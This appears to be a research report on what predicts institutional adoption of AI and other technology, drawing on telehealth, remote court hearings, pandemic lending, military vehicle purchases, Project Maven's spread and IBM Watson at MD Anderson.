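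In July 2025 the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Its GenAI.mil platform opened that December. A budget request drafted in July couldn't have produced money before October 2026, so the department must have paid for the platform with money it already had.

### Courts and banks

US federal courts send their own budget request to Congress, and the president has to include it in the national budget unchanged. Unlike most agencies, they have a technology fund that can carry unspent money from year to year. The law limits how they can spend income from public access fees, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the judiciary had spent some of it on things the law didn't allow. State courts depend on state legislatures and often on counties for money, so two courthouses in the same state can have very different budgets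 for the same software.

Banks can fund technology without a legislature's approval. JPMorgan Chase told investors that it would spend about $18 billion on technology in 2025. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia could overrun the budget for its new core system without asking a parliament, whereas the English courts service had to stay within a government-approved funding settlement. A bank's AI projects still have to compete for money with the upkeep of old systems. Nobody seems to have found a natural experiment for banks, since no law pays some of them to buy software and leaves others out.

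### Generative AI without a subsidy

Generative AI is a counterexample to the importance of budget lines. Medicare pays nothing extra when software drafts a visit note, and Discoveries in Health Policy (2026), a blog about Medicare payment, notes that the proposed software category excludes ordinary hospital IT and EHR modules. Yet most US hospitals reported using ambient documentation in 2025, while reimbursable AI tools had reached a tiny fraction of patients despite being on the market longer. The first measure counts hospitals and the second counts patients, but the gap is still large.

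Low upfront cost is probably a large part of the explanation. An EHR cost at least $10 million, about 9% of a year's operating costs for the average hospital in Dranove and colleagues' sample. If an ambient tool costs $200 a month per clinician (an illustrative price), a three-month trial with 50 clinicians costs $30,000, which a department head may be able to approve. A year's use by 300 clinicians costs $720,000, or 0.6% of the same hospital's operating costs, and the hospital can cancel if the tool doesn't work. Because the hospital risks so little, a subsidy that covers half the price matters much less for an ambient tool than for an EHR.

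Adoption also depends on who benefits. A hospital has a reason to pay for software that writes clinicians' notes, because it saves their time. When software finds a narrowed artery earlier, much of the benefit goes to the patient and the insurer rather than the hospital.

Money still matters. Even among hospitals that run Epic, those with higher operating margins were more likely to have ambient tools. Some hospitals may also recover the cost indirectly, since many use AI to suggest billing codes and fuller notes can justify higher charges. Most importantly, the new tools depend on EHRs that the government subsidized a decade earlier. If HITECH sped up the spread of EHRs by even two years, it probably also sped up the spread of the AI that now works inside them. Cost also becomes an obstacle again when a manager who paid for 50 licenses from a departmental budget has to find the money for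 3,000, and a count of hospitals that use AI somewhere will miss this.

### Planning cycles

An institution that has already fixed its spending may delay adopting even a cheap tool. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 managers and executives at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks between December 2025 and April 2026. These operators resemble defense, hospitals, courts and banks in that errors have serious consequences, regulators watch closely and some databases date from the 1980s.

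One interviewee said that an organization working in five-year planning cycles is "not nimble enough to take advantage of an emerging technology". Another said that four-year regulatory cycles meant missing opportunities if nobody had anticipated the investment early. If a new tool appears at a random point in a cycle, the average wait for the next cycle is two and a half years when cycles last five years and two years when they last four. The Pentagon budgets every year, but requests must go in so far ahead that the average wait is still about 21 months.

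One interviewee also raised price, explaining that company-approved tools cost money while staff could use public chatbots for little or nothing. Staff used public chatbots at all but one of the organizations. Several organizations tolerated this until they could fund an official product, most often Microsoft Copilot.

Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues say that interviewees often described this mismatch, but they attribute the remarks about four- and five-year cycles to one person each. They didn't measure how long any approved tool took to arrive, and senior managers may find it easier to blame a budget cycle than their own indecision. Interviewees also described suppliers switching on AI features in software that the organizations already paid for, which bypassed the budget cycle without anyone having planned it. Security teams found out afterwards.

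## Before-and-after studies of crises

In March 2020, hospitals and courts moved visits and hearings online within weeks, without waiting for a planning cycle. Researchers study such episodes by measuring how much people used a tool before the shock, at its peak and years later, and by listing the rules that officials suspended. The later measurement matters most for forecasting, because a peak may only reflect what people will tolerate in an emergency. We can calculate how much of the jump lasted:

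share of the jump that lasted = (later use − use before) / (peak use − use before)

If use rises from 1% to 41% and later settles at 11%, a quarter of the jump lasted.

A crisis can increase the need for a tool, lead officials to waive rules that blocked it, and bring emergency government money. These effects often end at different times, which helps researchers separate them. If the need fades while the rules stay waived, any fall in use probably comes from the reduced need.

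### Telehealth

Remote medical visits worked before the pandemic, and Medicare paid for them in rural areas. *Trends in Outpatient Telemedicine Utilization Among Rural Medicare Beneficiaries, 2010 to 2019* (Barnett, Huskamp and colleagues, 2021) reports sustained yearly growth, but the numbers stayed small. MedPAC (2023), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, counted 239,000 telehealth patients in traditional Medicare in 2019 and 14.2 million in 2020.

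The federal rules in this table come from KFF's *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026). The health department waived many of them in March 2020, and Congress has extended the main changes through 2027.

| Rule | Before the pandemic | After the waivers |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's location | Mostly rural areas, at an approved clinic or office | Anywhere, including at home |
| Technology | Two-way video | Telephone allowed for many services |
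| Clinician | Physicians and certain others, who had seen the patient within three years | Anyone who can bill Medicare, including for new patients |
| Services | A limited list | A longer list, including physical therapy and emergency consultations |

States control medical licenses, and a doctor usually needs one from the state where the patient is. According to *U.S. States and Territories Modifying Requirements for Telehealth in Response to COVID-19* (2020), 41 states were waiving some of their requirements in December 2020. The 2023 edition of the list, from the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), counted only two such states by May 2023, although 21 states had by then adopted a long-term or permanent way for doctors to practice telemedicine across state lines.

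*Telehealth and Outpatient Utilization* (Lee, Chun and colleagues, 2025) calculates the share of outpatient visits that were remote, using all traditional Medicare claims. The last column shows the result of the formula above.

| Visits | 2019 | Peak in 2020 | First half of 2024 | Share of the jump that lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All outpatient visits | 0.1% | 41.0% (April) | 6.0% | 14% |
| Behavioral health | 1.6% | 57.2% (December) | 38.4% | 66% |
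| Primary care | 0.03% | 47.3% (April) | 6.3% | 13% |
| Orthopedic surgery | 0.004% | 20.4% (April) | 1.2% | 6% |

The April peak in the remote share partly reflects a drop in ordinary care. Patients had 231 remote visits per 1,000 people that month, but total visits had fallen to 565 per 1,000 from a usual level of about 907. If total visits had stayed at their usual level, the remote share would have been about 26%.

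The long-run increase is still large. Even if telehealth had doubled every year from 2019 without a pandemic, it would have reached only 3.2% of visits by 2024, about half the actual figure. *Medicare Telehealth Flexibilities at Risk with Government Shutdown* (Mehrotra, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent share of about 5%.

Other measures of the same change give very different results. In CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), the share of patients who had at least one remote service in the year fell from 48% in 2020 to 23% in 2025. KFF describes use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level, but its baseline, the first quarter of 2020, includes the first weeks of the waivers. MedPAC (2021) counted about 100,000 telehealth patients in each of January and February 2020 and 1.7 million in March. The monthly rate of remote visits was about 50 times higher in early 2024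 than in 2019.

### Which of the three effects mattered

Medicare's waivers stayed in force while the share of remote visits fell from 41% to 6%, so need during the emergency probably explains most of the peak. But much of the remaining use still depended on the waivers, which lapsed on October 1, 2025, during a government shutdown. Mehrotra and colleagues compared the first 17 days of October with the previous three months, using records from health systems that run Epic. The remote share of visits fell by 24% for patients in traditional Medicare and by 13% for those in Medicare Advantage, whose private plans can cover telehealth at home under their own rules.

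The 11-point gap is a rough estimate of the effect of the lapse. It may be too low, because clinicians who stopped offering remote visits to one group may also have stopped offering them to the other. Clinicians had reason to expect that Congress would eventually pay them for October's visits, as it did in November, so a permanent lapse would probably have cut use further.

State payment parity laws, which require insurers to pay the same for a remote visit as for one in person, offer some evidence on whether payment affects telehealth use. *Does Paying the Same Sustain Telehealth?*, a systematic review, reports that telehealth at community health centers peaked at 61% in April 2020. A year later it was 42% in states with parity laws and 29% in states without them. Other studies in the review found smaller differences, including 4 points among cancer patients and 2.5 points in general outpatient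 records. Patients and clinicians in states with parity laws may also have already been more interested in telehealth.

Behavioral health kept two thirds of its jump in telehealth and orthopedics almost none, most likely because a therapist can do most of a session by video and a surgeon can't examine a knee that way. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *Telehealth vs In-Person Outpatient Mental Health Service Use and Spending*, found the same persistence when they grouped care by diagnosis instead of specialty. Telehealth made up 2.1% of mental health claims before the pandemic, 54.4% during it and 42.9% from 2021 to 2023. But the rules also differed. Congress permanently removed the location limits for mental health care in a law for 2021, so therapists could plan around telehealth while other clinicians waited for the next extension.

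### Remote hearings

Texas courts began using Zoom very quickly. An emergency order from the state's supreme court let judges require people to take part remotely. *Courts' Use of Zoom Hearings Plummets Post-Pandemic* (Elliott, 2023) reports one judge's recollection that the state's court administrator bought a license for every judge about an hour after the judge and other testers had settled on Zoom. *Texas judiciary marks one million virtual hearings* (Texas Bar Blog, 2021) dates the millionth hearing to February 3, 2021, by which time more than 2,000 judges had used the platform.

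The monthly average then fell by 90%, from about 108,000 hearings in 2020 to about 11,000 in 2023. These counts don't show what share of all hearings were remote or how the numbers differed by type of hearing. The Texas Judiciary reported just over 25 virtual jury trials among that first million hearings.

Texas courts kept remote hearings for a smaller set of uses. Since 2023 a rule has let judges allow or require remote appearances, but they need good cause or the parties' agreement to require one where a witness will testify orally. A remote jury trial always needs the parties' agreement. Judge Roy Ferguson, whose district covers about 20,000 square miles, still uses Zoom because it lets lawyers attend hearings in several counties on one day.

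NCSC's *The Use of Remote Hearings in Texas State Courts* (2021), based on 1.25 million minutes of judges' time in eight counties, found that remote hearings took about a third longer than hearings in person. Technical problems and unprepared participants caused much of the extra time.

Courts in England and Wales already had remote links before the pandemic. A 2003 law let some witnesses give evidence by video, and a pilot in two London courts in 2009 found that virtual hearings cost more than they saved. In April 2020 the courts service, HMCTS, estimated that about 85% of hearings on a single day were remote, though it could not verify the figure, as rightsnet (2020), a site for welfare advisers, noted. Later figures are more reliable:

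| Period | Share of hearings held by audio or video |
|---|---|
| Mid-May to December 2020 | Just over half |
| 2021 | 58% |
| 2022 | 44% |
| 2023 | 25% |

The 2020 figure comes from HMCTS's *Remote hearings* (2021) and the rest from the Bar Council's *A lens on justice* (2024). HMCTS largely stopped collecting the data in February 2023, so the last figure seems to rest on about a month of data. The earlier data also had gaps. The Transparency Project, a legal education charity, noted that the share of London courts sending in data varied from 25% to 89%.

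Remote hearings became much rarer even as the technology improved. In the Bar Council's surveys, the share of barristers reporting technical problems with video platforms fell from 77% in 2021 to 35% in 2023. Parliament also passed a law in 2022 that kept wider powers to use video in criminal courts. Judges choose the format of each hearing, and many went back to in-person hearings once the courthouses were safe, although about half of barristers wanted more remote ones.

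### Emergency lending

The Paycheck Protection Program gave US small businesses guaranteed loans that the government would forgive if the businesses spent most of the money on wages. Banks and other private lenders processed the applications. The program opened on April 3, 2020 and used up its first $349 billion in 13 days, as lenders made about 1.7 million loans. The Small Business Administration's main loan program had guaranteed about 52,000 loans in all of fiscal 2019.

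All three effects occurred at once. Businesses had lost their customers and needed money quickly. The government let lenders rely largely on what borrowers certified and dropped the usual requirements for collateral and personal guarantees. It also took on the credit risk and paid lenders a fee for each loan. The speed of the program is therefore weak evidence of how fast banks would automate their own lending, where they lose money on bad loans.

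*Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, 2024) compared automated lenders with traditional banks. An earlier version estimated that Black-owned firms were about 12 percentage points more likely than similar firms to get their loan from a financial technology company; the average likelihood was about 17%. When traditional banks automated their processing, their lending to Black-owned firms rose. This within-bank comparison is the stronger evidence because each bank serves as its own baseline, although banks chose when to automate.

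Automation also let bad applications through. *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?* (Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan, 2023) looked for warning signs such as unregistered businesses and several firms at one home address. The signs clustered in certain financial technology lenders, and suspicious lending by such companies was four times as high in 2021 as at the start of the program. These two studies measure who received loans and how many loans looked fraudulent, but not how many banks kept their automated systems for ordinary lending after the program closed in 2021.

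### Armored trucks for Iraq

In February 2005, US Marines in Iraq asked for 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles, whose V-shaped hulls deflect blasts from below. Roadside bombs were already a leading killer of US troops. The request stalled, and the Pentagon didn't award the main contracts until January 2007. That May, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made the vehicles the department's top purchasing priority, and about 1,500 were in Iraq by the end of the year.

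| Interval | Time |
|---|---|
| Marines' request to main contracts | 23 months |
| Main contracts to about 1,500 vehicles in Iraq | 11 months |
| Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, program start to first Army unit | About 12 years |
| Average major program, start to first usable capability (GAO, 2026) | 11 years |

The Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, an armored truck that the services developed over the same period, is a fairer comparison than GAO's average for all major programs, though it was a new design with more demanding requirements. GAO told Congress in 2009 that the mine-resistant program had moved quickly because it used only proven technology, kept requirements to a minimum and bought from several manufacturers. Congress had also provided more than $20 billion outside the normal budget process.

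The Pentagon signed the main contracts nearly four years into the war, so the danger alone didn't produce a fast purchase. Most of the 34 months from the Marines' request to the end of 2007 passed before the vehicles had high-level priority and money. The vehicles also suited the emergency better than the peacetime force, and the services gave away or scrapped thousands of them after the wars.

### COVID-19 prediction models

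Hospitals in 2020 also badly wanted software that could diagnose COVID-19 or predict which patients would deteriorate, and researchers responded with hundreds of models. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, a running review by Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, had assessed 606 prognostic models by 2022, counting both new models and tests of existing ones. It rated 545 of these (90%) at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look more accurate than it would be on new patients. Only 29 were at low risk. The most common flaw was too few patients.

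In *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021) screened 2,212 studies and examined the 62 that met basic quality standards. They judged none of the chest-scan models in those 62 studies fit for clinical use. Some studies had compared adults with COVID-19 to young children without it, so a model could score well by telling adults from children.

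The need was as urgent as it was for telehealth, but large, well-labeled sets of patient data could not be built in a few months. This supports the idea that a crisis speeds up the adoption of tools that already work but can't make unproven ones work. However, the reviews graded studies and didn't count how many hospitals used the models.

Two other cases complicate that reading. Epic's electronic health record already included a general deterioration score, and more than 100 US hospitals had it when the pandemic began to fill their wards. Many used it for COVID-19 patients before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. Singh, Valley and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating a Widely Implemented Proprietary Deterioration Index Model*, later tested it on 392 COVID-19 hospital stays and found an AUROC of 0.79, a moderate result. The hospitals had used the score because they already had it,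 so they were lucky that it performed this well.

A crisis can also spread a useless tool if someone has it ready to ship. During a wave of bombings in the late 2000s, Iraq's security forces bought more than 1,500 ADE 651 "bomb detectors" and used them at checkpoints. The device was little more than an antenna on a plastic handle and could not detect anything. A British court jailed its seller for fraud in 2013.

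The better predictor seems to be whether a tool is ready to deploy, meaning it is a finished product with a supplier, legal permission and staff who can start using it at once. Zoom, the armored trucks and Epic's score were all ready in their crises, as was Maven, the Pentagon's AI program, before the 2026 operations against Iran. Most of the COVID-19 models were only research papers. Whether a tool works matters more after the emergency, when people are free to stop using it.

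### What the design misses

Failed crisis purchases are harder to study than successful ones because institutions rarely publicize them and researchers rarely look for them. We know about the ADE 651, a fake bomb detector, largely because of a criminal trial. Suppose defense ministries make 40 emergency purchases and 10 succeed. If researchers write up eight of the successes and three of the 30 failures, the published success rate will be 73%, when the true rate is 25%.

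A shock also changes many things at once, slowing some projects while it speeds up others. COVID-19, for example, pushed English courts into remote hearings but delayed Common Platform. A study that follows only the tool that spread quickly will miss the projects that lost staff and attention to it.

### The 2026 jump in AI hacking ability

AI systems became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws in 2026, which gave banks an obvious reason to adopt defensive AI, such as tools that find flaws in their own code or spot intrusions. There is little evidence that banks adopted these tools faster as a result. No published study appears to compare banks' use of them before and after that improvement, or to compare banks with less exposed companies.

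The UK regulators' survey is not enough to settle the question, because its adoption shares cover every kind of AI and much else changed between the 2024 and 2026 rounds. Warnings from supervisors wouldn't be enough either, since banks may not change their tools when a supervisor tells them to prepare.

Banks' need for defensive tools has risen, but the earlier crises suggest that need alone doesn't bring quick adoption. The Marines waited almost two years for a contract. Emergency funding matters less for banks, which control their own budgets, than it did for the Pentagon. The main question is whether supervisors or banks' own risk committees now approve defensive tools faster, which dated approval records from before and after the jump would show.

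## Case histories: Project Maven and the role of champions

Project Maven, the US military's best-known AI program, is a useful case history because all four proposed predictors appear in it, most with public dates.

### How Maven spread

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out vehicles and people in the footage. The backlog had been building for years, so it doesn't count as a crisis. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, ran the project, and troops in the Middle East were using its first models by December 2017.

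Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after thousands of its employees signed a letter against the work. Palantir, which sells software for combining data, stepped in soon afterwards and has been the main contractor since, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Maven now refers to both a set of image-recognition models and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that puts detections, troop positions and other data on one map and lets the user match a target with a weapon. In 2022 the Defense Department split responsibility for them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery, took the image models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the Smart System's licenses. The handover was slow, and one official blamed Congress (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project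 Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*). The image models became a program of record in late 2023, but the Smart System did not.

In May 2024 the department signed a five-year contract for the Smart System worth up to $480 million. Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, described it as extending the system to thousands of users at five of the 11 combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as transport. A year later the department raised the contract's ceiling, the most it may order, to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The ceiling doesn't show how much money was set aside or spent.

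The US air campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. On March 9, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September. That month, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every combatant command already used the system.

| Date | Step | What came first |
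|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Work founds the project | A senior backer |
| 2018 | Google leaves and Palantir joins | None of the four predictors |
| From 2020 | The 18th Airborne Corps tests Maven in exercises | A champion, the corps commander |
| May 2024 | Contract for up to $480 million | Use by the corps and other early users |
| May 2025 | Ceiling rises to nearly $1.3 billion | Use by more than 20,000 people |
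| By March 2026 | Use in every combatant command | Integration and the contract |
| March 9, 2026 | Order to create a program of record | Wide use, then nine days of war |

The timing of integration is harder to establish than that of the other predictors, because integration grew along with the system. Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources through the platform in 2024, before most of today's users had joined. Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO, said the platform had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. Stanley is promoting his own department's product, but an officer who no longer has to copy detections from one screen to another has an obvious reason to keep using it.

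### The corps that went first

The 18th Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina, did much of the early work to make Maven usable for soldiers. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes this work in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024). Starting in 2020, the corps ran a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers used the software to find and strike targets, told the engineers what had gone wrong and tried again.

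The study's best-known finding is that the corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Iraq cell had more than 2,000 people, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

That is a hundredfold difference, but an exercise is easier than a war because planners choose the targets and no enemy is firing back. Twenty years of better computers and communications would also have shrunk the 2003 cell without AI. The finding supports the claim that the corps got much more done per person, but not that Maven alone was responsible.

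Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps from 2019 to 2022, is also the best candidate for a champion in this history. He backed the exercises, although testing another office's software was not a normal part of a corps commander's job. His support is documented from about four years before the Smart System contract. In 2022 he took over Central Command, which became one of the first five commands under that contract and then the main user of Maven in the war with Iran.

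Work and Cukor fit the definition of a champion less well. Both had influence, but Work founded Project Maven and Cukor ran it, so promoting it was part of their jobs.

### Did the war speed it up?

James Mazol, the senior research official who gave the GenAI.mil counts, credits the war with much of Maven's growth. He said about 50,000 people used the Smart System in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

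This growth is less impressive compared with the earlier figures. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, so its user base was doubling about every six months before the war, but it took about eight months to double between January and September. At the earlier rate, Maven would have had about 127,000 users by mid-September. Even if "more than 100,000" means 120,000, which would be almost on the old trend, it's hard to find a wartime jump in these numbers.

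As with GenAI.mil, nobody has published how the users are counted, so the totals could include people who logged in once. The war may also have changed how intensively people used the system, which a count of users would not show. A shortage of secure computing may also have slowed growth, since Mazol called computing power one of the department's biggest challenges.

As in the earlier crises, the system was already in place when the war began, and the war's stronger effect was on how people used it. According to CSIS, the military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before the platform existed. Stanley put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

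### Speed and accuracy

Target counts measure speed, not whether the targets were correct. The public evidence on accuracy is limited and old. Military Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, showing that Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer models are probably better, but the Pentagon has not published results for them.

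On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* puts the number above 170, most of them students. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so it is unclear how much the software contributed and how carefully anyone checked its recommendation.

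In March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) described doubts about the use of AI in targeting. Those doubts did not visibly slow adoption. On October 1 the Marine Corps extended Maven licenses to all authorized personnel in covered commands (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). In November the Coast Guard included Maven in its modernization plan (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*).

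This fits poorly with the idea that conservative institutions move slowly because errors have serious consequences. The people harmed by the Minab strike were outside the institution that chose the tool. A hospital that killed patients with faulty software would face lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, while the Pentagon has so far faced an unpublished inquiry and bad press.

### Changing a supplier in wartime

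Maven's language models came from Anthropic, the first leading AI company to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In a contract dispute in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted the right to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models within six months.

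A federal judge permanently blocked the label in August (Prior, 2026, *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban, Clearing Path For Palantir*), but by then the Pentagon was well into replacing Anthropic's models. In March, Palantir's chief executive had said that the company's products were still integrated with them. On October 11, its chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that the Pentagon had already replaced them with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). The department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

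The swap therefore took at most about seven months, during a war. Sankar has a commercial interest in saying it went smoothly, and no independent assessment has appeared. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, had earlier said he couldn't easily turn on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work.

Both remarks fit the integration hypothesis. Getting a new model onto a classified network takes months of work, but the users' screens, data feeds and training stay the same because they belong to the platform. The platform is much harder to replace than any model inside it. Forecasters should therefore treat the Pentagon's adoption of a new model and its adoption of a new command system as very different events.

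### Did the Pentagon meet its deadline?

Feinberg's memo contained almost two dozen instructions to complete by the end of September 2026. Officials had to move the Smart System's administration from the geospatial agency to the CDAO, transfer responsibility for its security approval and shift its contracts to an existing Army agreement with Palantir. The memo allowed the research office to change the timeline if a task would harm delivery to troops, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition*. Probasco told the outlet that the schedule felt aggressive for a program that had grown so fast.

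The public record since then is inconclusive:

- In early August the department had a new program director, Army Colonel Molly Solsbury. A Pentagon official said that the department was "continuing to evaluate programmatic options", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026). That was eight weeks before the deadline.
- On September 22, Harper's report on the user counts still described the transition as an order to be completed by the end of the month.
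- On October 8, Prior (2026), in *Palantir Technologies*, an article aimed at investors, stated that the department had designated Maven a program of record. It cited no document, and Feinberg's March memo could be all that lies behind it.
- On October 20, Vincent's article on the Marine Corps licenses didn't mention program-of-record status. The Pentagon, Palantir and the Marine Corps did not immediately answer questions.

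The Pentagon does not appear to have confirmed that it met the deadline. It may have finished the paperwork, but in August officials still seemed undecided about what the program would look like. One idea was to fold Maven into a larger program for connecting all the military's sensors and weapons. Solsbury's official CDAO biography says she supports experimentation and helps the services expand and integrate the system, which sounds more like managing a rollout than running an established program.

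People who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop in August also had doubts about results, and cautioned that the department had disclosed little about progress beyond "fragmented deployments". The Pentagon official gave no direct answer when asked whether every command could access the latest version. So "used in every combatant command" may mean anything from a full operations center to a few accounts, just as "a hospital that uses AI" is ambiguous.

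The designation also needs funding, and the Pentagon asked Congress for more than $1.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to expand access to Maven.

### Did the budget line follow the use?

People often cite Maven as a case in which use came before the budget line, which is right if the budget line means the program of record. When Feinberg ordered the Smart System made a program of record, almost nine years after the project began, it was already in every combatant command and had at least 50,000 users.

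The claim is wrong if "budget line" means any dedicated money. The Defense Department committed to a contract of up to $480 million when Maven had thousands of users, and raised the ceiling when it had over 20,000. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) paid for licenses centrally, so a command could sign up without using its own budget. Each round of funding came after small-scale use and before wider use.

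Program-of-record status came too late to predict Maven's spread. The May 2024 contract was a better predictor and would have given up to 22 months' notice that the system would reach every command, although the contract was itself partly a result of earlier success. A regression of adoption on program-of-record status would wrongly count growth that had already happened as an effect of that status.

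Maven delivered its first usable capability in about eight months, compared with 11 years for the major weapons programs in GAO's average. The comparison is imperfect, because image-recognition software that runs on existing drone footage is much easier to deliver than a ship or a satellite. Maven also spread slowly from one headquarters to the next, which offset part of the time it had saved at the start.

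### What champions do

A champion's work has four parts. The first is finding money, often from an account meant for something else, until the tool has a regular budget line. The second is winning exceptions from rules that would otherwise stop or delay the tool. Stanley told Defense One that security approval was one of the hardest bottlenecks to get around, and that getting from a public call for proposals to approval for use on a network could take 18 months. A general who wants the tool can press for temporary approval, but a captain probably can't.

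The third is training colleagues, or making sure somebody does. Champions are usually more convincing than a vendor's trainer because they do the same job as the people they teach. The fourth is taking responsibility for mistakes. A clinician who fears being sued over an algorithm's mistake may try the algorithm if the head of department has said in writing that the department will answer for its mistakes.

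Institutions can try to create champions by appointing them. In its October message, the Marine Corps told commands to name an implementation lead for Maven. An appointed lead can take care of the training, but can't necessarily find money or win exceptions, and may not care much about the tool.

Senior officials can also push a tool onto people who did not ask for it. Wakeman (2026), in *Pentagon hands Palantir up to $244M in no-bid work*, reports that in August 2026 the Pentagon ordered agencies in a memo to find uses for Palantir's software, and that it arranged up to $244 million in work without competition. This is an order from above rather than championing, and the 2004 review of service organizations found that such orders are better at getting people to start using a tool than at getting them to continue.

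### What the research on champions can show

Health care has the most research on champions, but most of it can't test whether they have a causal effect. *Inside help* (Miech, Rattray and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 199 articles published between 1980 and 2016. Only four randomly assigned a champion to one group and not the other. The studies consistently described champions as a positive influence, but in most of them the researchers already knew how the project had turned out.

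The 2022 review by Santos, Graham and colleagues was stricter, looking for studies that could separate a champion's effect from the effects of whatever else an organization did at the same time, such as training sessions and reminders. The team read about 2,090 articles in full and kept 35. Results were most favorable for uptake by whole organizations. For use by individual clinicians or patients, and for patients' health, results were mixed or there were too few studies.

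A champion can plausibly get a hospital to buy a tool, but there is much less evidence that a champion gets doctors to use it every week.

Without data on failed projects, it is hard to know how much the presence of a champion should change a forecast. Suppose that 30% of projects succeed and that 90% of the successful ones had a champion. If 80% of the failures also had one, learning that a project has a champion raises its estimated chance of success only from 30% to 33%. If only 30% of the failures had one, the estimate rises to 56%. Interviews about successful projects can provide the 90% figure but not the share of failures that had a champion, which affects the forecast just as much.

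### Thirteen judges who went first

The closest thing to a study of champions in courts is the National Center for State Courts' (NCSC) work with early adopters. Its *Judicial use of generative AI* summarizes 13 one-hour interviews from October and November 2025 with state and federal judges in ten states, from trial judges to justices of states' highest courts. The interviewers worked with a group that NCSC runs with the Thomson Reuters Institute and promised the judges anonymity.

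The main benefit the judges named was saving time on routine tasks. All of them insisted that judges must remain the ones who decide. They worried about invented citations, confidential documents, and what the public would think. Some feared that young lawyers would not learn skills that older lawyers had picked up by doing the work themselves. Others expected people without lawyers to use AI to file more and longer documents, swamping the courts.

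The interviews don't show whether enthusiasm spreads. There is no group of ordinary judges to compare these 13 with, and because the 13 are anonymous, nobody can check whether AI use grew faster in their courthouses than elsewhere.

Being an early adopter also doesn't make a judge a champion. Judges have a lot of freedom in chambers, so one can start using an AI research tool without persuading anybody, and colleagues are just as free to ignore it. A general can order a corps to run an exercise with new software, but even a chief judge has little power over how colleagues prepare their opinions. We therefore expect courts to have scattered early users but slow spread, which fits the low routine use in the survey of federal judges.

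### Watson at MD Anderson

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, one of the leading US cancer hospitals, had money and powerful backing for an AI project and still failed to get it into use. In 2012 it began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor, a tool that read patients' records and suggested treatments. The tool used Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011.

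Lynda Chin, who chaired the hospital's department of genomic medicine, led the project. Her husband, Ronald DePinho, was the hospital's president, so the project had a champion with unusually good access to the hospital's leadership.

The University of Texas System, which owns the hospital, audited the project in 2016. The auditors found that the hospital had paid outside companies $62.1 million by the end of that August, about $39 million of it to IBM and most of the rest to the consultancy PwC. The total didn't include the hospital's own staff time. No doctor was using the tool to treat patients outside a test, and IBM had stopped supporting it that September.

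The auditors also found that the tool did not work with the hospital's new electronic health record system. The team had built and tested it with the old system, and nobody had updated it after the hospital switched to Epic in March 2016. Doctors therefore could not have used it with current patients' records, however good its advice was.

An outside observer could have predicted this, because the hospital chose Epic in 2013, about three years before it switched. By 2014, the observer could have known when the switch would happen and whether the tool would work with Epic. The missing connection is therefore a better predictor than most factors that people name in hindsight.

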